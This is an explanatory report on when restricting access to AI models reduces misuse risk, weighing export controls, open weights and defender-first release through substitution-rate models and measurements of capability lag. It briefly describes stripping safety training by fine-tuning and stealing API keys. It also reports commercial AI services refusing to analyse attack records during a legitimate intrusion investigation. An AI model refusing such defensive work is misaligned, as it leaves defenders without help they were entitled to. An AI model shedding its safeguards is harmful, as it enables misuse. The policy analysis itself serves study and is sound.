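# When restricting access to AI models reduces risk, and when displacement offsets it

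## What is restricted, by whom and against whom

An access restriction is any rule or decision that limits who may use, download or build a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model, or who may buy the chips for it. Governments restrict access mainly through export controls and licences. Companies restrict it by choosing which customers may use a new model and whether to publish the model. These restrictions are usually meant to keep capabilities such as expert help with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from people who would do harm with them.

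Containment here means keeping a capability from particular people. Elsewhere in AI safety, it often means confining a running AI system so that it cannot act outside a test environment, which is a separate problem. A restriction's containment gain is the harm it prevents or delays, before subtracting its side effects.

### Frontier models and their weights

Most of the debate concerns frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included letting a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading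 human control. They wrote "could" because developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and some of the proposed rules have to apply before anyone has found out.

The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. Researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but that program is not a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested training computation as a first proxy. Under the European Union's AI Act, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Gomes (2026) objects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that such thresholds give regulators little control over smaller models that people can download,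 alter and run on consumer hardware.

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's servers. Users send requests through a chat application or, from another program, through an application programming interface (API). Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can log it, refuse it, close the account it came from, or take the whole model offline. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Once downloaded, it runs on the user's own hardware, and the developer can neither see what the user does with it nor switch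 it off. Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers. But a determined person will find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can undo that training. Hosted models can be vulnerable too, because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's API with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A provider who discovers such an attack can change the service for everybody, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that people install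 it.

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications, APIs and fine-tuning services, to the publication of weights, data and code with no conditions on use. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so "open-weight" describes their models more accurately than "open source".

### Six points of restriction

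Between the factory that makes a chip and the person who types a question there are several places where somebody can say no.

| Point | Who decides | What the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments, through export controls that manufacturers and dealers must follow | Sales of high-end AI chips to certain countries or buyers |
| Cloud computing | Governments set the rules; cloud companies check their customers | Renting, at a distance, chips that the customer could not buy |
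| Weights | The developer, through its security; governments, if they extend export controls to weights | Theft, leaks and transfers of a trained model |
| Hosted use | The provider, through its terms and customer checks; governments, if they require a licence | Use by excluded persons, firms or countries, and particular kinds of request |
| Public release | The developer, unless the law requires a licence | Downloads by anyone at all, or general availability of a hosted model |
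| Information owed to authorities | Legislatures and regulators | Secrecy about a model, its tests or its incidents; the developer may still proceed |

An export control is a law that requires government permission to transfer an item, software or technology to a foreign place or person. Chips suit this kind of law better than anything else in AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms, like trained models, are easy to share, and many people can use them at once. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that a seller can withhold. A few companies dominate the main steps of chip production, officials can count the chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a data centre that uses enough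 power to be noticed.

A chip rule acts early, though. It affects who can train a large model or run one for millions of users, but has much less effect on someone who downloads a small existing model. Sastry and colleagues list its weaknesses: better algorithms and hardware make a given quantity of restricted chips less important, some dangerous narrow models need little computing power, and buyers have a strong incentive to evade the rule. Renting from a cloud company is one way to evade it, so cloud computing needs its own entry. One policy they discuss would require cloud companies to report large training runs to the authorities.

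Restricting access to a model's weights is mostly a matter of securing them against theft. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a model's weights. They also say that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some of the necessary protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, would take years to build.

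Companies have so far made most decisions about hosted use and release. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. In Project Glasswing, for example, a provider gave a frontier model to a small group of large US firms so that they could find flaws in their software, while its terms barred Chinese and Russian firms (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). This is a case of defender-first access, in which selected defenders get a model before its wider release so that they can fix weaknesses.

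A licence is official permission that a developer or provider must have before it releases a model, exports it or opens it to a class of users. A reporting duty only requires the company to tell an authority about a model, its tests or its incidents, and the company can go ahead without permission. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and discussed licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. A government that adopts registration and reporting without licensing can learn about a dangerous model without gaining the power to stop it.

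### Who bears the effects

A restriction falls on at least five groups, and they have little in common.

The stated targets of a restriction are often hostile states, organised criminal groups and other well-resourced attackers, who also have the most ways around it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several: stealing the weights, buying API access through an intermediary, turning to a comparable foreign release, developing a model independently, or distilling a hosted model, which means training their own model on its answers. A substitute is any model or route that gives an actor enough of the restricted capability for a given purpose. The purpose matters because a model that is good enough for finding software flaws may be useless for carrying out an intrusion autonomously. The substitution rate is the speed at which a class of actors obtains a substitute while the restriction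 holds. Commey models it as a constant chance per unit of time, so a rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years.

Opportunistic misusers, by contrast, will use a dangerous tool if it is easy to get, but they will not mount an operation to steal one. Even a safeguard that an expert could remove in an afternoon may be enough to stop them. A public release gives them nearly all of a capability that they would otherwise have gone without.

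Defenders are the people who find and repair weaknesses, including security teams and the many volunteers and small organisations that maintain widely used software. Providers may include large firms among their selected partners, but they usually leave out volunteers, who also lack attackers' other routes to access. Not everyone agrees on who counts as a defender. A Chinese company patching its own products is doing defensive work, but Project Glasswing's terms exclude it along with any Chinese attacker.

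Most of those a rule affects are ordinary users, such as businesses, researchers and individuals, and almost none of them intend harm. If they can only use hosted models, they may have to share their data with the provider, pay its prices and accept its conditions. With open weights, they can keep sensitive data on their own machines or adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves.

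The last group is states without frontier developers, which means most states. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI work requires. He also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A government outside those two countries can run somebody else's open-weight model at home or send its data abroad to a hosted one. Using a hosted model creates dependency, meaning reliance on a foreign or single supplier that can withdraw access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* concludes that if providers keep releasing models first to selected firms in selected countries, the security of a country's software will depend partly on whether that country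 has access.

### The disputed claim

Access restrictions can reduce real risk, and the case for them is strongest where a capability is extreme. If a model would let many more people make a pathogen, preventing even a few of them from using it is worth a great deal of inconvenience to others. It is disputed whether this gain shrinks or vanishes where people have no governed alternative, meaning a lawful and supervised way to obtain the capability, such as monitored cloud access for vetted users. Gomes argues that restriction without such alternatives may produce displacement, the movement of users from the restricted channel to others that are often less supervised. Even if this is right, restrictions may sometimes work, and some attackers may be displaced under any policy. Assessing the claim requires a comparison with what people would do instead. Marginal risk is based on the same idea,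 since it is the risk that a model adds beyond what its available substitutes already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead, because each new release may add only a little risk to the one before it while a long series of acceptable steps adds up to a large increase.

Supporters of restriction answer that a delay need not be complete or permanent to be useful. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, lays out their reasoning before rejecting it. AI systems are improving at coding and scientific research, and at some point those skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a novel bioweapon. There are enough people who would like to do so, including terrorist groups. The proposed remedy is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control that here means keeping the capability in few hands. Some strategists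 combine it with deterrence between the AI superpowers and aim nonproliferation at rogue actors, so the policy can still work if a rival superpower builds the same model. Each year that terrorists lack the capability gives governments time to stockpile vaccines, DNA synthesis companies time to start screening orders, and software maintainers time to patch vulnerabilities.

Toner also wants the preparation but disagrees about how to get time for it. She would rely on adaptation buffers, which the notes to a podcast interview with her, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, define as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. This interval exists even without restrictions, because the first model with a capability is usually expensive and cheap imitations come later. She considers using the interval well more realistic and less authoritarian than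 trying to stop the spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take a middle position. They argue that limiting diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows and that it impedes good uses along with bad ones, so they urge adaptation as a complement.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a weaker one, because a trained model can be transferred without them.

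The time gained by restricting access can still be useful, but it is limited. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a study of AI in offensive hacking, finds that restrictions on particular models still gain time against particular attacks on particular products, but gain less at the general level at which politicians discuss them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A few months may be plenty of time for a software company to ship a patch, but far too little for a country to build a vaccine stockpile. The delay only helps if the people who have to prepare aren't also waiting for access.

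## Who is delayed: attackers, defenders and their substitutes

Restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get what it can do. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, the restriction delays defenders longer. Commey gives a short formula for determining whether this happens. Whether it is a good enough reason to release the model is a separate question, and the answer depends on several quantities that nobody has measured.

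### What each side would have anyway

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own copy to show that withholding the weights was futile, since a malicious actor could easily do what they had done. Other developers of similar models borrowed the argument from computer security that attackers would get the knowledge anyway and defenders needed it to prepare.

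In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether that argument works outside computer security. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from each other, and partly on whether they have the skill and resources to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific insight helps highly capable people, working code helps weaker programmers, and model weights help people who could not pay for a training run.

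Defenders also need a fix that they can spread. Software flaws usually have one, since the vendor can often write a patch within weeks that closes the hole completely and send it out over the internet. Such fixes are harder to come by in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

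Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would be harder to fix than software flaws. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their reasoning applies less to AI models whose main danger is finding software flaws, because those flaws can be patched. But much of the recent evidence on access restrictions comes from cybersecurity, and generalising from it to fraud or biological weapons would repeat the mistake they warned against, which is assuming that other harms can be fixed as easily as software flaws.

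Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a developer should ask what decision it wants the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that withholding is pointless because a rival will soon publish the same thing. Commey, by contrast, counts rivals' releases among the attackers' substitutes. That is reasonable for a single laboratory with foreign competitors it can't influence. But for laboratories that could agree on a common policy, or a government that regulates all of them, part of the attackers' substitution rate depends on their own decisions.

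### Four policies and three groups

Commey turns the question of what people would get anyway into a waiting time. A laboratory already has an AI model with both harmful and protective uses, and a planner who cares about society as a whole ranks four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach a hosted or gated model on the provider's terms
- defender-first access for a limited time, followed by public release
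- immediate open weights with default safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

Sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders all use whatever AI models they can get. Opportunistic misusers become more numerous as access becomes easier. Commey counts variety among defenders as an added benefit, because people who maintain different software in different languages and countries catch problems that many identical security teams would miss.

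While the restriction holds, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group's waiting time follows an exponential distribution because its substitution rate, λ, is constant. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each rate is the sum of the rates for the group's different routes to a substitute. In an invented breakdown, the adversaries' 0.95 could consist of 0.2 for theft, 0.25 for purchases through intermediaries and 0.5 for foreign releases. Under either kind of open release, both groups have the capability immediately.

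He also sketches where the rates come from: each group puts effort into finding a substitute until more effort is no longer worthwhile. A group that values access more, or is better at getting round controls, has a higher rate. Attackers may well be such a group, but that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Commey scores a policy by adding up its benefits minus its harms over time, discounting later years at a baseline rate (ρ) of 0.35 a year. Harm has two parts, one that depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do and one for opportunistic misuse. Commey also subtracts a one-off penalty for irreversible losses, and this penalty is higher for open weights because nobody can recall them.

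### Time with the capability

Proposition 1 compares how long each group has the capability under restriction. Someone who obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it for good has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. Averaging over the exponential waiting time gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted time rises with λ, so attackers get more of it than defenders if and only if they substitute faster. At the baseline, attackers get 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years, and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90.

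The average difference is a little over two months, but at these rates defenders still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

If the laboratory released the weights at once, both groups would have 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years. The restriction therefore takes about 0.95 years from defenders and 0.77 from attackers. Commey calls this access inversion, because a policy meant to help defenders takes more time from them than from attackers. But the restriction still removes more than a quarter of the attackers' time, which could justify the defenders' loss if the attacks are destructive enough.

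### What release adds to each group

A government may care more about a particular date, such as the end of a patching programme, than about discounted time. By time t, a group under restriction has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release only adds something if the group has not found one yet. If the AI model is worth q units of capability to the group, Proposition 2 gives the average gain from release as

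q · e^(−λt)

After one year at the baseline rates, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it then adds about 39% of its value for attackers and 50% for defenders.

Equal usefulness is a strong assumption, and Commey drops it in his baseline, where q is 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Defenders still gain slightly more at one year (0.47, against 0.43 for attackers). Before about seven months, though, attackers gain more, because their faster search hasn't yet made much difference.

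He gives two counterexamples to the idea that release always favours defenders. In the first, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. This could happen if defenders could easily buy a comparable service that turned attackers away. After a year, release adds 0.82 to attackers and 0.22 to defenders, who mostly had the capability already. In the second, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at 2 a year against 0.5, but the AI model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release adds 0.68 to attackers and 0.61 to defenders.

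Opportunistic misusers rarely look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero. When λ is zero, e^(−λt) equals one at every date, so release gives them all of q, even if the same release adds little for a state agency.

Reports on attackers mostly fit this picture. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its assessment of the threat up to 2027, expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source AI models. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* summarises Anthropic's account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, in which individuals, criminal groups and state-sponsored groups ran attacks that would once have needed a team of specialists. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case,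 of illicit distillation, involved the company's most advanced models. Anthropic selected these cases for their novelty, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

Opportunists do have some substitutes, however. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр*, a news report on findings by Google's threat analysts, describes criminals who steal companies' login details and API keys to avoid paying for computing. They resell access on underground forums for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure usage. A stolen key gives access only to the models its owner could use, so this market is a bigger problem for account bans than for a restriction that limits a model to a dozen firms. Even if the market gave opportunists a substitution rate of 0.3 a year (an invented figure), release would still add 74% of the full uplift at the end of the first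 year.

These increments measure gains in capability, not harm or benefit. Commey multiplies each group's gain by the damage or protection that the group produces with each unit of capability, then adds a penalty for irreversibility. A release can do net harm even if defenders gain more capability than sophisticated attackers, because the opportunists' gain also counts.

### When faster attackers tip the balance

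Proposition 3 gives the attackers' substitution rate at which open release becomes better than controlled access. It uses a simplified version of the model in which harm rises linearly with the attackers' capability.

Suppose that attackers have no substitutes at all. Controlled access then keeps the capability from them for good, and this may give it a large advantage over release. The advantage shrinks as λ rises, because attackers increasingly get the capability anyway. It can shrink by at most the total harm that attackers would do if they had the capability from the start. Let θ be the original advantage divided by that total harm. If θ lies between 0 and 1, there is exactly one threshold:

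λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Controlled access is better than release only below this rate. If a unit of attacking capability does as much harm as a unit of defensive capability prevents, Commey's baseline values for safeguarded open weights give a θ of about 0.53 and a threshold of about 0.39 a year. Release is then the better choice if attackers would wait less than about two and a half years on average.

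If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better even against attackers who find a substitute instantly, because it still stops everyone else. θ reaches 1 when the harm from opportunistic misuse is about three and a half times its baseline value and the other inputs are unchanged. If θ is zero or less, the other benefits of open access are large enough to make release better even when attackers have no other route.

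Substitution is fastest when a hostile state has already built or stolen an equivalent AI model. Restricting one more model does nothing to hinder that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. The case for restriction then depends entirely on other misusers and on irreversible losses. Those risks can be large, so a hostile state's access to an equivalent model isn't enough to rule out restriction.

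Proposition 4 accounts for the diversity of defenders. If diversity makes defenders more productive, the threshold falls, provided that open release reaches sufficiently more of them than controlled access does. Commey adjusts this comparison for safeguards that hinder defenders and for the time excluded defenders spend waiting. At his baseline the condition holds easily, at 0.87 against 0.12, but those figures depend on the assumption that controlled access achieves only 18% of the defensive reach of open weights. In practice, the effect depends on how many of the people who could download the weights would use them for security work.

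### Which policy comes out best

For the full comparison, Commey replaces the straight line with a curve, so that the loss grows disproportionately as the gap between attackers and defenders widens. He then tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and records which policy gives the highest welfare in each.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
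|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first access, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data, so 43.6% is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right policy. The simulation is more useful for seeing which inputs change the ranking.

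Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the opportunistic misuse range and in 38.2% in the highest. The attackers' substitution speed has a smaller effect, and the share of combinations in which controlled access is best falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share in which safeguarded open weights are best rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as the defenders' variety becomes more productive.

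Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip out the safeguards, so both kinds of open release give them the same capability. The default safeguards affect only everyone else. In the baseline case, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective.

The choice of ranges changes the results as much as most of the inputs do. Using the same equations, Commey finds that controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrows all the ranges. When he widens them, it is best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

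The baseline ranking also depends heavily on the assumed benefits of openness, which include privacy, competition and local control. Commey sets these at 0.34 a year for safeguarded open weights and 0.08 for controlled access. Over the whole period, that difference is worth about 0.74 units of welfare, more than twice the margin by which safeguarded open weights beat controlled access at the baseline. Without it, controlled access wins that comparison, even though attackers still find substitutes faster than defenders. Commey calls the ordering of these benefits his most consequential structural assumption. The baseline ranking is therefore weak support for safeguarded open weights if the benefits are thought to be small or if security is the only concern.

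### How well the assumptions hold

The simulation treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, but some substitutes reach both groups on the same day. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model and six smaller versions under a permissive licence. Propositions 1 and 2 still hold in such cases, because each calculation uses only one group's waiting time, but the simulated harm changes. The worst periods under restriction are those when attackers have a substitute and defenders don't, and at the baseline rates these take up about 0.45 of the 2.86 discounted years. Shared releases make such periods rarer, so for given rates, assuming independence makes controlled access look somewhat worse than it is.

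But publishing a model's weights doesn't always give everyone equal access to it. When Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running them on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A state agency can probably get that many, but a volunteer maintainer almost certainly can't.

The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend. At 0.95 a year, an attacker has a 21% chance of finding a substitute within three months and a 15% chance of still lacking one after two years. If substitutes mostly arrive when a rival developer catches up, hardly any attackers will have one in the early months, and nearly all will have one once the rival catches up. With the same average wait, the restriction could then protect people better at first and worse later than a constant rate implies.

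The restriction may also change the rates. If a tighter restriction makes a substitute more valuable, Commey's account of effort implies that attackers and defenders will both search harder for one. He calculates each group's effort separately and leaves the case in which they react to each other for later work.

Access is also a matter of degree, though Commey's model treats a group as having either an adequate substitute or nothing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares scores on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, the AI model that Anthropic supplied to firms in Project Glasswing, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Whether GLM-5.2 is an adequate substitute depends on the task. In July 2026, the model-sharing company Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its own systems, and commercial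 AI services refused to analyse records that contained real attack commands. According to Commey, Hugging Face's team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. Chinese AI models seem to have been much less adequate for finding new flaws. Firms with Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities relative to Chinese firms, which were limited to domestic AI models or other tools available to them.

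Some defenders without access shifted their work to other software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* tracks outside researchers, most of them independent individuals, who look for flaws in other companies' software and had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend. Even so, defenders who lack the best AI model can still protect someone. An analysis that counts their loss of access as a complete loss of the AI's defensive value therefore leaves out some of this shift.

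A more serious problem is the delay between getting an AI model and being protected by it. Commey's baseline sets this delay to zero. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead follows each software flaw week by week in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the defender's patch once it ships. The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship the patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install everywhere.

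Landolt and colleagues calculate what happens when an attacker and a defender who both have GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, both move to Mythos Preview. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. The paper's estimated success rates for Mythos Preview imply that the attacker would take about seven weeks to develop an exploit independently, and the defender about ten to ship a patch. Equal access therefore leaves the defender behind in this game, while getting the model before the attacker helps.

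Landolt and colleagues' numbers are no more reliable than Commey's, since they come from five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, who estimated success rates from benchmark results. The team also assumes that attackers have no substitutes, so they cannot use a model that the laboratory withholds. This makes withholding look more effective than it would be against an attacker who can steal or copy the model.

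Commey tests delays in an extension where attackers still have substitutes. There, immediate safeguarded release is better than defender-first access only when defenders put the weights to effective use sooner than sophisticated attackers do. That may not happen, because defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, while attackers can use a tool that often fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, points out that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them difficult to adopt in these sectors.

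Dividing the people involved into three groups is also crude. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A criminal gang might have plenty of money and know no biology, while a lone graduate student might know biology but have little money. They would differ in how quickly they could find a substitute and how much they could do with it, and which of them had the advantage might depend on the capability. AI is also blurring the line between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, because investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker's skill from how elaborate the attack is.

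The most useful numbers would be how long particular attackers and particular defenders each need to obtain an adequate substitute. Commey lists both among the quantities that nobody has measured. Researchers can measure how long a comparable AI model takes to appear, but an attacker may steal access before then, and a small defender may need months afterwards to get the model working.

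## How much time a restriction buys

Based on how fast the cost of training a capable AI model falls, a strict control on training might hold for a year or two. Open-weight models usually match closed ones sooner, within three to seven months on most recent measurements, although in July 2026 they were still much weaker at some of the most dangerous tasks.

### Why controls weaken when nobody changes them

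In August 2026, RAND, a US research organisation, published *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), which treats the spread of a dangerous capability as the result of many private decisions. In this framework, actors try to acquire a capability if it is worth more to them than it costs to get. After a leading laboratory demonstrates a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms need fewer calculations and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even if the rules stay the same and nobody becomes more malicious.

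The authorities are willing to tolerate access by only some of these actors. As demand grows, they have to keep more of them out, and enforcement may eventually take more work than they can sustain. According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Falling costs alone therefore don't guarantee failure.

Export controls and rules on cloud access make AI models more expensive to acquire, so some actors who were close to buying decide against it. Sytsma expects such tools to buy a limited period, which a government can lengthen by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly. If the number of organisations able to afford a capability rose from 5 to 500, inspecting each of them would take about a hundred times as much work, but an automatic check at a few large cloud companies might take only a little more. A follow-up report,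 RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), adds that users respond to the relative cost of monitored and unmonitored access, so a badly chosen restriction can speed up uncontrolled spread.

Falling costs help the leading developers as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a quantity of computation H(i), and an algorithm turns that computation into a performance

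p = A(H(i))

Better hardware and algorithms let every actor, including the biggest spender, get a better AI model for the same money each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. A given level of performance also becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the biggest spenders and reach others later.

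Supervising a few large developers can therefore cover a newly dangerous capability at first, but it covers less of the risk as other actors catch up. The leaders may extend their advantage by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret, but they lose it where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a large budget no longer buys a noticeably better program.

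A lead in performance is also worth more in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer could use its best AI model to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work in biotechnology, where even a much better model might not help defend against a dangerous use of an older one.

### From falling costs to years of delay

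Some simple arithmetic, which comes from neither RAND nor Pilz and colleagues, gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that the cost of acquiring a capability falls by a factor f each year and that a control multiplies the cost by k. After t years the controlled cost is k / f^t times what the uncontrolled cost was at the start. The two are equal when f^t = k, so the control buys

t = ln k / ln f

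years. Anyone who could not yet afford the capability will be able to afford it that much later than they otherwise would.

| Annual fall in cost (f) | Control doubles the cost | Control multiplies it by 10 | Control multiplies it by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 0.25 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

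Stricter controls have diminishing returns. Raising costs a hundredfold instead of tenfold only doubles the delay, and few governments could do so without stopping a lot of legitimate business.

The delay also depends on how much the capability is worth to each actor. Suppose the capability costs $100 million today, f is 3, and a control raises the price to $1 billion. A group willing to pay $10 million would wait 2.1 years without the control and 4.2 years with it. A group willing to pay $200 million could buy the capability immediately without the control, but would wait about 1.5 years with it. A state willing to pay $1 billion wouldn't wait in either case. The control delays the actors who value the capability most by the least time, and these actors are often its stated targets.

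Figures from Pilz and colleagues imply that f was between 3 and 4 for the years up to about 2022. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year. Computation per dollar doubled about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms halved the computation they needed every nine months. Together, these two trends give a similar factor of about 3.6 a year. The higher values in the table allow for faster progress.

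The formula assumes that the control stays equally effective. If smugglers and intermediaries learn to get round it more cheaply, k falls and the delay shortens. The formula also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but they drop suddenly when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable AI model. Anyone with suitable hardware then has to pay only to run the model, not to train one. If a group can download and run such a model after six months, a chip control that would have held it back for two years holds it back for only six months.

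### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured this interval for cyber capabilities in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with a closed model of about equal performance and counts the months between their releases.

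Part of the test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in fields such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. GLM-5.2's results were comparable at all four levels of difficulty, but only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the hardest tasks.

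AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

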